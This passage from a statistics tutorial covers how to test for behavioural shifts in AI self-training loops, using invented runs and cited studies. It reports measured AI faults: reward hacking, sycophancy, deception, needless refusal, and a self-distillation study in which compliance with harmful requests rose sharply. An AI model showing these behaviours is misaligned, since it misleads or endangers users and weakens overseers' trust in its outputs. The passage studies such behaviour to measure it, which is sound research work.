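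A laboratory that plans its runs can avoid this. If it runs the loop and its control six times each, in random order and with the same data sources, the 12 runs can be split into two groups of six in 924 ways, and the laboratory does not need to allow for differences between versions. It can also pair the runs, for instance by starting both runs in a pair from the same retrained first model, and then apply the sign-flip test to the differences within pairs.

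### Counting the runs that moved one way

When the size of an effect varies a lot, researchers sometimes count how often it goes in each direction. Africa and Mani (2026) took this approach in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar outputs to related prompts or across repeated samples, mostly by using the model's own outputs. They started with models they had deliberately given one of four faults, applied one of seven training methods and measured the fault again. Each run was a single pass of training, so the results show the direction of one step, not a trend over rounds.

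Their main measure is "sign consistency", the share of runs in which the fault became less common:

| Fault | Runs | Share in which it fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming the scoring rule) | 175 | 63% | < 0.001 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training) | 160 | 72% | < 10⁻⁷ |
| Spurious correlations (relying on misleading cues) | 173 | 50% | 1.0 |
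| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% | < 10⁻¹⁰ |

The p-values come from a binomial test, which assumes the runs are independent. They are not, because the study applied several methods to each starting model. For each fault, it had 27 starting models (five smaller models with five seeds each and two larger ones with one seed each) and about six runs per starting model. If the directions of runs from the same starting model have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5, and every z-value shrinks by a factor of about 1.6.

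The z value falls from 6.6 to about 4.2 for sycophancy, from 5.6 to 3.5 for emergent misalignment, and from 3.4 to about 2.2 for reward hacking. The sycophancy result remains strong, but the reward hacking result would no longer be convincing after a correction for testing many combinations. The correlation of 0.3 is only an assumption, but the calculation shows which findings depend on treating the runs as independent.

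The 27 starting models come from only seven base models, and the results depend heavily on which base model is used. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the plain Llama 3.1 models, but barely changed it (−0.2 points) in the versions their developer had trained to follow instructions. Running more seeds on the same seven base models would not show how the methods affect other base models.

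Counting how many runs rose or fell also ignores the size of the changes. With one method that trains on pairs of prompts, sycophancy rose in 13 of 20 runs, which is compatible with chance, but the average rise was 10 points. A report should give the individual changes alongside the count.

### Multilevel models

A multilevel model represents each source of variation separately and estimates them all at once. For a loop that a laboratory has run several times, a simple version is

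y_ir = (α + aᵢ) + (β + bᵢ)r + e_ir

where y_ir is the score of run i at round r. The average starting level is α and the average slope is β, which is the quantity that a claim about the recipe concerns. The terms aᵢ and bᵢ are the deviations of run i from those averages, and e_ir is the remaining noise in each score. The standard deviation of bᵢ measures how far the true slopes of different runs lie apart.

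When every run has the same rounds and the same number of prompts, the multilevel model's estimate of β is the average of the separate slopes. For the invented data, the estimate is again 0.98 with a standard error of 0.38, the same as from the simple t-test. A multilevel model becomes useful when some runs stopped early, when several runs share a first model, or when the researcher wants to know where the variation comes from.

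For instance, the variance of the six slopes is 0.93² = 0.87. Sampling replies gives each slope a standard error of about 0.45 points, which accounts for 0.20 of that variance. We can attribute the remaining 0.67 to training, as an estimate, which gives a standard deviation of 0.82 points. Even unlimited replies per prompt would therefore reduce the standard error of the mean slope only from 0.38 to 0.33.

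*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) splits the variation in this way for small reinforcement-learning agents that learned to act in grid worlds. Evaluation noise accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds for agents with a memory, 37% for agents without one and 25% for the difference between the two. Most of the variation between seeds was therefore real. But evaluation noise accounted for 75% of the variance in one measure of learning speed, because agents without a memory all learned at nearly the same rate.

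The study used a crossed model, in which every trained agent faces the same set of test maps. The invented laboratory has the same design, since all six runs use the same 400 prompts. If those prompts happen to be ones on which the loop has an unusually strong effect, all six slopes will be too high together. The spread between runs does not reveal this, and a t-test on the slopes leaves it out. With n runs and m prompts, the variance of the mean slope is approximately

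σ²(runs)/n + σ²(prompts)/m + σ²(rest)/(nm)

More runs do not reduce the middle term. In the original run, differences between prompts accounted for up to 0.035 of the variance of the per-prompt change from round 0 to round 4. This gives a standard error of at most √(0.035/400)/4 = 0.0023, or 0.23 points per round. Combining it with the t-test's standard error of 0.38 points gives 0.45 points and raises the p-value to just above 0.05. The borderline evidence for the recipe may therefore hold only for these 400 prompts. The laboratory could reduce this uncertainty with little compute by testing the saved models on more prompts.

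With few runs, multilevel software can give misleadingly small p-values. Some programs compare the ratio of estimate to standard error with the normal distribution instead of the t distribution. For the invented slopes, this would turn a p-value of 0.049 into 0.010. The software may also estimate the variation between runs as exactly zero and then treat the scores from all the runs as one large independent sample. With so few runs, the t-test on the slopes is a good check on the multilevel model's p-value.

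### Showing that a recipe causes no shift

A researcher who claims that a recipe causes no shift needs an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses lower and upper margins for the average slope, then uses two one-sided tests to check whether the true value is above the lower margin and below the upper one. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the average slope is practically zero as defined by those margins. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margins.

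Suppose the laboratory also runs its control loop six times, and that it decided beforehand to ignore average slopes smaller than 0.5 points per round, or 2 points over the whole loop. The control slopes are 0.6, −0.5, 0.2, −0.7, 0.4 and 0.3:

- mean slope: 0.05 points per round
- standard error: 0.21 points
- test against the upper margin: t = (0.5 − 0.05)/0.21 = 2.1, p = 0.045
- test against the lower margin: t = (0.05 + 0.5)/0.21 = 2.6, p = 0.025
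- 90% interval: −0.38 to 0.48

Both tests pass, so on average the control recipe causes no shift large enough to matter. The first three control runs would not have been enough to show this. Their mean is also close to zero, but their 90% interval runs from −0.8 to 1.0.

Attributing the shift to the ingredient missing from the control requires a direct comparison of the two loops. Their average slopes differ by 0.93 points, with a standard error of 0.44, and a t-test that allows for different spreads gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07. The evidence that the loops differ is therefore still inconclusive, even though the original passed a test for a shift and the control passed a test for the absence of one.

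An equivalence test on the average also cannot rule out opposite shifts in individual runs. If half the runs rose by 2 points per round and half fell by 2, the average change would be zero. A claim that the recipe rarely shifts behaviour is about the share of runs that shift, so it needs the same kind of calculation as the 0 of 10 above.

### What three runs can show

Many studies train three times, which is often all they can afford. To reach a two-sided p-value of 0.05 in a t-test, the mean slope has to exceed the standard deviation between runs by a factor that falls quickly as runs are added:

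| Runs | Mean needed, in standard deviations | Smallest one-sided sign-flip p | Smallest two-sided sign-flip p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

This is partly because the standard error shrinks with more runs, but mostly because three runs estimate the standard deviation so poorly that the threshold from the t distribution is very high. The first three invented slopes, 1.8, 0.9 and −0.4, have a mean only 0.7 times their standard deviation, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.35.

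Three runs are enough when the effect is much larger than the variation between runs. In *RealGuard* (2026), the smallest model for screening unsafe content was trained with three seeds and scored on average 1.21 points higher than an earlier model of the same size. This gain is about seven times the standard deviation between the new model's runs, and the p-value is 0.006 before correction for testing three model sizes. But the test treats the earlier model's score as a fixed number. It therefore shows that the new recipe usually beats that one trained model, but not how the two recipes would compare if the older one were also run with new seeds.

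The t-test reaches such small p-values only because it assumes normally distributed scores. For tests without that assumption, the number of runs limits how small the p-value can be. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared models trained on an answer key written by a language model with models trained on an "oracle" key. After three runs each, every score in one group was below every score in the other, but an exact two-sided permutation test could not give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.1. Three more runs per group lowered that limit to 2/924, or about 0.002, and the groups still did not overlap, with averages of 0.726 and 0.911.

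Three runs can also disprove a claim that a loop always raises sycophancy, if one of them clearly lowers it. If all three raise it, the result is still compatible with the loop raising sycophancy in as few as 37% of runs, since 0.37³ is about 5%.

### Variation within a run as a substitute

Repeating a loop multiplies the compute it needs, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the variation between runs from a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) propose using how much the score fluctuates over the last few pretraining checkpoints, measured as the standard deviation of those scores divided by their mean.

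To test whether fluctuation within a run predicts variation between runs, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with a billion parameters each. Ten differed in their initial weights and ten in the order of the training data. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more at the end of a run also tended to vary more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. Heineman and colleagues argue that the fluctuation within a single run is therefore a reasonable estimate of the variation between runs when training many large models is too expensive.

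The correlation supports using the measure to choose between benchmarks, but it does not show that the two kinds of variation are the same size. If runs always differed by three times the fluctuation within a run, the correlation would be perfect, but error bars based on the fluctuation would be three times too narrow. The evidence also comes from the end of pretraining, where scores change slowly, rather than from loops that fine-tune a model on its own text.

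*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* points out that variation within one training run includes any steady movement of the score as well as jitter. In a loop, that steady movement is what the researcher wants to test. The five scores of the original invented run have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, but a straight line accounts for 94% of their variance. Treating all of that variance as noise would inflate the noise estimate and make the trend harder to detect.

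Subtracting the line first causes the opposite error. The scores then scatter by only 0.8 points, which gives the slope a standard error of 0.25 points per round, but the slopes of the six runs have a standard deviation of 0.93, almost four times as large. A seed can make a whole run steeper or flatter while leaving its scores close to their line, so the scatter around the line doesn't measure this effect. The loops of Roe and colleagues show that this can happen in practice, since the first model's training largely determined whether a trait could grow at all in the later rounds.

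Another shortcut can overestimate the noise. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested combinations of design choices in small language models. The study ran each combination once and estimated the noise from the spread of the measured effects, assuming that most of the choices had no effect. This estimate was 0.0102 in units of the training loss, almost three times the 0.0036 later found from repeated runs. An overestimate that large could have hidden real effects.

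A single run can be enough for some measurements. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts one seed for quantities such as generation speed, if the measurement hardly varies across repeated batches. It rejects one seed for a 2-point accuracy gain from training and for any claim that a method is stable across runs. A claim that a training loop steadily shifts behaviour also needs repeated runs. If the laboratory can run the loop only once, it can use the fluctuation within that run to choose a less noisy measure of sycophancy, but it should limit its claim to the models it has trained.

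## Many behaviours, many settings and repeated looks

So far the laboratory has tested only sycophancy. Many studies score a loop on a long list of behaviours, try several settings, check the results as they arrive and report whatever stands out. All of this makes a trend more likely to appear by chance.

### Twenty behaviours and no shift

Suppose a laboratory scores 20 unrelated behaviours at rounds 0 to 3, and the loop shifts none of them. Either an unbroken rise or an unbroken fall would look like a finding. Under the exchangeable null, 2 of the 24 orderings of four scores are unbroken, so each behaviour has a probability of 1/12 of showing such a trend. Under the random-walk null, where chance changes accumulate, all three steps go the same way with probability 2/8, or 1/4. The probability that at least one of the 20 behaviours shows an unbroken trend is then:

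- exchangeable null: 1 − (11/12)^20 = 82%
- random-walk null: 1 − (3/4)^20 = 99.7%

On average, the laboratory would find 1.7 such trends under the exchangeable null and 5 under the random-walk null. A fifth measurement lowers the two probabilities to 29% and 93%.

Real behaviours are usually correlated, which makes a false trend somewhere on the list less likely than if they were independent. If all 20 scores always moved together, the probability under the exchangeable null would be 1/12, the same as for one behaviour. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* simulates a milder case, in which four equally good models are compared in pairs. At least one of the six tests was falsely significant 19% of the time, against 26% for six independent tests. When behaviours are correlated, several trending together may also reflect a single accident of training.

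### Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it below 5% by dividing the cut-off of 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee with more power. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results reported as significant.

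Suppose the laboratory scored eight behaviours in its six runs and tested the average slope of each with a two-sided test. The p-value for sycophancy is 0.049, as before:

| Behaviour | p-value | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.001 | 0.05/8 = 0.0063 | 1 × 0.05/8 = 0.0063 |
| Needless refusal | 0.008 | 0.05/7 = 0.0071 | 2 × 0.05/8 = 0.0125 |
| Deception | 0.020 | 0.05/6 = 0.0083 | 3 × 0.05/8 = 0.0188 |
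| Reward hacking | 0.022 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | 4 × 0.05/8 = 0.0250 |
| Sycophancy | 0.049 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | 5 × 0.05/8 = 0.0313 |
| Power-seeking | 0.20 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | 6 × 0.05/8 = 0.0375 |
| Hopelessness | 0.45 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | 7 × 0.05/8 = 0.0438 |
| Hostility | 0.70 | 0.05/1 = 0.0500 | 8 × 0.05/8 = 0.0500 |

Holm's procedure checks the p-values from smallest to largest and stops at the first one above its cut-off. The p-value for overconfidence is below its cut-off but the one for needless refusal is not, so the laboratory can report a shift only in overconfidence.

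Benjamini-Hochberg finds the last p-value in the list that is below its cut-off and accepts every result up to that point. Here that p-value belongs to reward hacking, so the laboratory can report four behaviours, including deception, even though deception's p-value is slightly above its own cut-off. Sycophancy fails under both procedures.

Software often prints adjusted p-values, which a researcher can compare directly with 0.05. Holm's adjusted value is the p-value times the number of tests remaining, but it can never be lower than the previous adjusted value. Deception gets 6 × 0.020 = 0.12. Reward hacking would get 0.11, so the procedure raises it to 0.12. Equal adjusted values therefore do not imply equal evidence. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, reports three comparisons that all ended up at 0.065 because of this rule.

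Holm's procedure suits a short list on which any false alarm would be a serious problem, such as the properties a developer names in a public safety claim. Its guarantee holds no matter how the behaviours are correlated. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a long screening list whose hits the laboratory will test again in new runs. Its standard guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive correlation.

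The choice of correction method can decide whether a result is significant. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for help that goes beyond what the user asked for, tested whether models' scores on one of its measures correlated with their scores on six existing benchmarks. Three of the six correlations were significant both before correction and under Benjamini-Hochberg, but none were under Holm.

Whether a behaviour passes the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also depends on the other behaviours tested with it. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that many true effects raise the p-value cut-off for everything else. For example, a behaviour with a p-value of 0.03 fails if it is tested alongside one with a p-value of 0.60, because the smaller of the two has to be below 0.025. It passes alongside one with a p-value of 0.0001, because the larger only has to be below 0.05. Adding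 measures that are certain to change, such as reply length, therefore makes it easier to report the others as significant.

Corrections for multiple comparisons reduce false alarms but make real shifts easier to miss. The shift in deception is not significant after the Holm correction, but a laboratory deciding whether to release the model should still follow it up.

### A permutation test on the largest statistic

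Holm's procedure can be too strict for behaviours that overlap, such as sycophancy, flattery and agreement with false claims. A permutation test on the largest statistic uses the correlations in the data themselves. With six runs, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the t-value of the average slope for each of the eight behaviours, ignoring its sign.
2. Choose one of the 64 ways to assign a plus or minus sign to the six runs. Where a run gets a minus, reverse all eight of its slopes together.
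3. Recalculate the eight t-values and keep only the largest.
4. Repeat this for all 64 assignments.

A behaviour's adjusted p-value is the share of sign assignments in which the largest t-value across all behaviours is at least as large as that behaviour's observed t-value. Reversing the signs of all the slopes in a run together preserves the correlations between behaviours. The test assumes that, if the recipe does not shift behaviour in a consistent direction, any pattern of slopes in a run is as likely as the same pattern with every sign reversed.

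Testing the largest statistic across behaviours helps most when there are few runs. With six runs, the smallest two-sided p-value from a sign-flip test is 2/64, or 0.031. For eight behaviours, Holm's procedure would multiply this by eight to give 0.25, so no behaviour could pass. The test on the largest statistic can still give a p-value of 0.031.

If the laboratory has only one run, it could instead shuffle the order of the rounds, using the same shuffled order for every behaviour. This test assumes the rounds are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, so it gives too many false positives when chance changes accumulate across rounds.

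### Which tests to count

The correction has to cover every behaviour the laboratory tested, including those it leaves out of the report. *evalci* compares nine models and highlights eight of the comparisons, but corrects for all 36. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) corrects for all 28 pairs of systems on each benchmark, so the size of the correction does not depend on which systems perform best. Suppose the laboratory had tested 20 behaviours and dropped 12 with p-values above 0.05. Benjamini-Hochberg would accept four behaviours if applied to the remaining eight, but only overconfidence if applied to all 20.

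A laboratory that names one primary behaviour before seeing any scores does not need to correct that behaviour's test for multiple comparisons. The test has a 5% chance of a false positive however many other behaviours the laboratory measures. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, similarly advises that trials with several measures of a patient's response give one primary importance and use the others as an informal check.

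In the invented example, the p-value of 0.049 would need no correction if the laboratory had named sycophancy as its primary behaviour in advance. If it picked sycophancy from the eight behaviours afterwards, the result is not significant under either procedure.

### Reporting the best round or setting

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours those that were high by luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. If K models have the same true level and their scores have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation τ, the highest score exceeds the true level by κτ on average, where κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal values (about 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16).

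In the invented example, the noise that differs between rounds is about 1.3 points. If nothing changed, the highest of rounds 1 to 4 would still average 1.3 points above round 0. Testing that difference at the one-sided 5% level would give a false positive about 14% of the time.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect on 75 training runs. They split the test questions in half, used one half to pick each run's most accurate checkpoint (a saved version of the model), and compared it with the final checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used for picking, but only 0.05 points better on the other half (interval −0.22 to 0.34).

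Picking the checkpoint with the best test score sometimes inflates the result only slightly. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) chose a safety classifier's checkpoint again using separate validation data. On a scale from 0 to 1, that checkpoint's test score was at most 0.019 below the best test score of any checkpoint.

Picking a setting can bias a result more, because it also selects for chance differences between training runs. Suppose the laboratory had tried 16 settings once each, none of which shifts sycophancy on average. If the slopes varied between runs as much as in the six repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 0.93 points per round, the largest of the 16 would average 1.77 × 0.93 = 1.6. That is close to the original run's slope of 1.8, so a report that showed only this setting would look much like the original invented result. Roe and colleagues avoided this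 problem by reporting that they ran 270 trials in their sweep and that a trait grew in 12 of them.

Scoring a chosen checkpoint on new prompts is enough to correct for luck in the evaluation used to choose it. *PragReST* (2026) chose its checkpoints on newly generated questions that shared no items with its test benchmarks. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) had no separate set, so it repeatedly split its 100 prompts, chose a checkpoint on one half and scored it on the other. But a setting whose only run drifted upwards by chance will also score high on new prompts, so the laboratory has to rerun that setting with new training seeds and exclude the original run from the test.

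Statistical corrections only partly address the winner's curse. In *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a correction reduced the inflation of leaderboard scores, but models with nearly equal scores remained hard to rank.

### Tuning the loop on its own evaluation

A laboratory may also adjust the loop after each evaluation, for example by changing the filter or the learning rate, and keep the changes that move the score. The score then partly measures how well the laboratory has fitted the loop to the evaluation prompts.

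In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied this in loops where models rewrite their own instructions instead of their weights. In each round, the model proposed four new versions of its instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. When the set had 16 questions, the score on it after 20 rounds was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen questions, depending on the model and task. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On one task, sorting bank customers' queries, the score on the fixed questions rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on unseen questions fell by 0.6.

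Scoring the first and latest instructions on only 64 questions that the loop never used for selection removed the average bias. A single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points, so detecting gains of a few points would take several hundred questions.

In a study of three rounds of self-training on a Qwen model, Xu and colleagues ran null tests, which compare an unchanged model with itself. One common measure counts the problems that a model never solved before training but solves at least once afterwards. They evaluated the untrained model twice, with 128 attempts per problem each time, and by this measure it appeared to gain 7 of the 25 problems it had not solved the first time.

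Requiring at least two correct answers removed all seven false gains. But that rule had been fitted to one comparison, and across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, it still produced false gains on 5.8% of unsolved problems. Xu and colleagues replaced it with an exact test for each problem and a correction for false discoveries. This method detected no changes in separate evaluations of the untrained model. They also attributed an apparent 10-point drop in the model's refusals to a test with too few questions.

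### Checking until the result is significant

Testing the same comparison again as data accumulate is known as optional stopping if a significant result ends the study. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how such repeated tests raise the false-positive rate. Pocock gives the rates for two-sided tests at the 5% level, along with the stricter cut-off that each test needs to keep the overall rate at 5%:

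| Planned looks | Overall error at the 5% level | Corrected cut-off per look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.0221 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

Five independent tests would give at least one false positive 23% of the time. The rate here is 14% because each look includes the data from earlier looks.

These figures apply approximately when a laboratory adds prompts to compare two fixed models, or adds runs to test a recipe. Suppose the invented laboratory had planned to test its slopes after six runs and again after twelve. The p-value of 0.049 after six runs would be above the cut-off of 0.0294, so the laboratory would have to continue to twelve.

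Pocock's rule uses the same cut-off at every look. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* compares it with the O'Brien-Fleming rule, which for five looks uses cut-offs of 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.0085, 0.0228 and 0.0417. The O'Brien-Fleming rule makes early stopping very difficult but leaves the last test almost as powerful as a single planned test.

Even with a valid rule, studies that stop early tend to overstate the effect, because they stop when the estimate happens to be high. In the chapter's simulation, the true effect was 0.35, but the average estimate in the significant trials was 0.53.

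Adding rounds until a trend appears changes the false-positive rate, because each new round is a different model. If nothing changes between rounds, a laboratory that runs a one-sided Mann-Kendall test at the 5% level after each of rounds 3 to 6, stopping at the first significant result, will report a false rise 9.5% of the time. The rate is higher if chance changes accumulate from round to round. Choosing which stretch of a long run to show also makes a false rise more likely. A random walk has a 12.5% chance of rising in all three of a given set of consecutive rounds, but a 51% chance of rising three times in a row somewhere in ten rounds.

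### Tests that allow any number of looks

Anytime-valid tests keep their error rate no matter how often a researcher looks at the data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes them as bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the null is true. Large winnings are evidence against the null.

Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, applies such a test to AI agents that decide whether to keep changes to their own instructions. It also works for comparing two rounds of a training loop on the same prompts. The laboratory starts with a stake of E = 1 and ignores prompts on which the two models get the same verdict. For every other prompt, it updates

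E ← E × (1 + λ(2w − 1))

where w is 1 if the reply flipped to sycophantic and 0 if it flipped back. With λ = 0.5, a flip to sycophantic multiplies E by 1.5 and a flip back halves it. If flips in either direction are equally likely, the probability that E ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The laboratory can therefore check after every prompt and stop as soon as E reaches 20.

Between rounds 0 and 4 of the invented run, 48 replies flipped to sycophantic and 20 flipped back, so E ends at 1.5^48 × 0.5^20, or about 270. This is strong evidence of a net shift in this run, no matter how many times the results were checked.

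Being able to look at any time reduces the test's power somewhat. With λ = 0.5, E tends to shrink unless more than 63% of the flips are upward, so the test will usually miss a weaker shift. A smaller λ, fixed in advance, is better for detecting weaker shifts. If the same bet were applied to the directions of whole runs, it would take eight upward runs in a row for E to reach 20, so a few planned looks are more practical when runs are expensive.

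When checks are very frequent, the protection of an anytime-valid test is worth its drawbacks. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranking 200 times. Methods designed for a single look made an error in 30% to 51% of simulations, compared with 1.6% for an anytime-valid test.

The guarantee covers one comparison on new prompts. Hu and Tang note that it no longer holds if a loop first picks the best of several candidates or reuses the same prompts in later rounds. A laboratory that tests many behaviours this way still has to correct for how many it tests.

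### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means making a dated record of the planned analysis before collecting the data. For a training loop, the plan should name the primary behaviour, the round to test and the number of looks. It should also give the rules for choosing a checkpoint and excluding broken models, and state what happens if no model qualifies.

Hu and Tang fixed five hypotheses before the first of 336 runs. One was that the gap between a loop's own score and its accuracy on unseen questions would shrink with more questions, and this held in most settings. The other four had less support. None of the planned alternatives to keeping the best-scoring version improved whole runs, and an accuracy loss that had appeared in three exploratory runs did not recur. Without the plan, readers could not have known that the hypotheses came before the results.

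Plans can also fail in unexpected ways. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, set a rule in advance for choosing a checkpoint, but no checkpoint met it. It then waived one test item, on which the model accepted a user's false claim about its identity, and the released model still fails that item. The paper lists this and four other departures from the plans, so readers can judge how much they matter.

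### The case of "Progressive Misalignment"

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) report one of the largest behavioural shifts from a training loop. They trained models on 20 harmful requests that the starting models refused or answered safely. The teacher received each request with a harmless cue, such as "Excellent", and the student learned to match the teacher's token probabilities without the cue. The loop was continual, with the student becoming the next teacher after every update.

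They measured compliance on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests. In the version that trained on the teacher's replies, with "Excellent" as the cue, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B. With the control cue, "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same.

These figures come from selected models. Abdel Sadek and colleagues excluded models that gave degenerate output, such as endless repetition, in more than 5% of replies. From the remaining epochs (passes through the 20 requests), they chose the one with the highest combined score on 88 SORRY-Bench questions and 63 from another benchmark, StrongREJECT. For the main Qwen result, this was epoch 6.

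Lucky evaluation scores could explain only a small part of the reported 66-point rise. A compliance rate measured on 88 questions has a standard error of at most 5.3 points. If the highest-scoring of 50 equally compliant models had been chosen, its score on those questions would be about 12 points too high on average. The 88 questions make up a fifth of SORRY-Bench, so including them in the final score would add only about 2.4 points. Degenerate replies could add about 5 more if the judge counted all of them as compliant.

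Abdel Sadek and colleagues also chose the control cue's epoch for the highest score and still found no rise, which is further evidence against selection as the explanation. However, the control is not neutral, because its wording encourages refusal. In the main Qwen comparison, the chosen control model had also trained for only two epochs, against six for the "Excellent" model. A better control kept the cue "Excellent" but never updated the teacher. Compliance did not rise either, which suggests that repeatedly updating the teacher matters.

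Selection limits what the result shows about the course of the loop. The 97% was measured at a favourable epoch, not at a round fixed in advance. With enough further training the models become degenerate, and the exclusion rule removes those later rounds. The evidence is therefore strong for a large net shift up to the chosen epoch, but weaker for an increase at every round. The learning rate also varied between some conditions. If the researchers chose it because it produced a large rise, a typical setting would show a smaller one.

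Each average comes from three seeds, and how far the result extends to new runs depends on what those seeds varied. In several of the paper's other experiments, the three seeds only changed how a single trained model sampled its replies. If that is also true of the main result, the small spread between seeds does not measure run-to-run variation. Large rises appeared in two model families and with more than one cue, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain them, but they do not show how often a given recipe would produce such a rise.

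The experiment with harmless training requests involved more selection. Randomly generated harmless requests had not caused misalignment in early tests, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues searched for ones whose training updates would make compliance more likely on a held-out part of SORRY-Bench. When Qwen3 14B trained on its own replies to the selected requests, compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to 53%, but its StrongREJECT score did not rise significantly. The gap may be partly due to differences in how the two benchmarks score replies, but the search had also used questions only from SORRY-Bench. The experiment shows that some harmless requests have this effect, but it does not show that this is typical.

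## Choosing the number of rounds, prompts and runs

The six runs of the invented loop had an average slope of 0.98 points per round, with a borderline p-value of 0.049. Before training anything, a laboratory can estimate how likely a study of a given size is to detect a given shift. It can also work out whether to spend its budget on more rounds, prompts or runs.

### What makes one run's slope vary

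Suppose the true slopes of different runs have a standard deviation of σ_b, and each score has independent evaluation noise with a standard deviation of τ. The least-squares slope multiplies each score by (r − r̄)/Σ(r − r̄)², so the noise adds τ²/Σ(r − r̄)² to the slope's variance. For rounds 0 to R, the sum of squares is R(R + 1)(R + 2)/12, which gives

variance of one run's slope = σ_b² + τ² / ( R(R + 1)(R + 2)/12 )

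*Power formulas for mixed effects models with random slope and intercept* (Zhao and Edland, 2021) uses the same formula to plan clinical trials, with patients in place of runs. In its Alzheimer's example, detecting a treatment that slows decline by 25% takes 360 patients per group in an 18-month trial with a test every three months, and 296 in a 24-month trial. The longer trial reduces the noise term but not the differences between patients.

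Take a loop with four rounds after the start, 400 new prompts at every round, evaluation noise of 2.1 points and run-to-run variation of 1.0 point per round. The variance of one run's slope is 1.0² + 2.1²/10 = 1.44, so its standard deviation is 1.20. (Reusing the same prompts at every round would reduce the noise term.) The laboratory could improve on a study of six such runs in several ways:

| Design | Standard deviation of one run's slope | Standard error of the mean slope | Reduction in standard error |
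|---|---|---|---|
| 6 runs, 400 prompts | 1.20 | 0.49 | |
| 6 runs, 1,600 prompts | 1.05 | 0.43 | 12% |
| 6 runs, unlimited prompts | 1.00 | 0.41 | 17% |
| 12 runs, 400 prompts | 1.20 | 0.35 | 29% |

Doubling the runs helps more than any number of extra prompts, because evaluation noise accounts for less than a third of the variance.

### How many runs to plan

To detect an average slope of Δ in a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the laboratory needs about

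n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/Δ² + 2

runs, where V is the variance of one run's slope. The final 2 allows for the higher thresholds of the t distribution in small studies. For a slope of 1 point per round, the first term is 11.3, and the total is about 14 runs. Six runs would have had a power of just under 40%, so their borderline result is unsurprising. With three runs, the loop would have to shift behaviour by about 4 points per round, or 16 points in total, to give the study 80% power.

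Comparing the loop with a control loop takes more runs because both averages are uncertain. The first term doubles to 22.6, so each arm (group in the comparison) needs roughly 23 runs, or 24 with the allowance for the t distribution. The two arms together need about 46 runs instead of 14.

This assumes that slopes vary equally in both arms. Zhao and Edland warn that patients can differ more under treatment because they respond to it differently, so a study sized using only untreated patients may be too small. The same could happen in a training loop if feedback amplifies early chance differences between runs. If slopes varied by 1.5 points in the original loop and 1.0 in the control, the study would need about 33 runs per arm.

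Using the same seeds in both arms may reduce the number of runs needed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) shows that if the arms have equal variances, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the results of runs that share a seed. Sharma compared learned tax policies with and without a basic income in a simulated economy and found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison with 44 runs, the paired interval for the change in wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027, and the unpaired interval was −0.097 to 0.018.

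In a language-model loop, the correlation may be much lower, because the same random draws produce different text once the weights differ. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number of runs needed to about 14 per arm. Pairing does not reduce the number if the correlation is zero, and it makes the comparison less precise if the correlation is negative.

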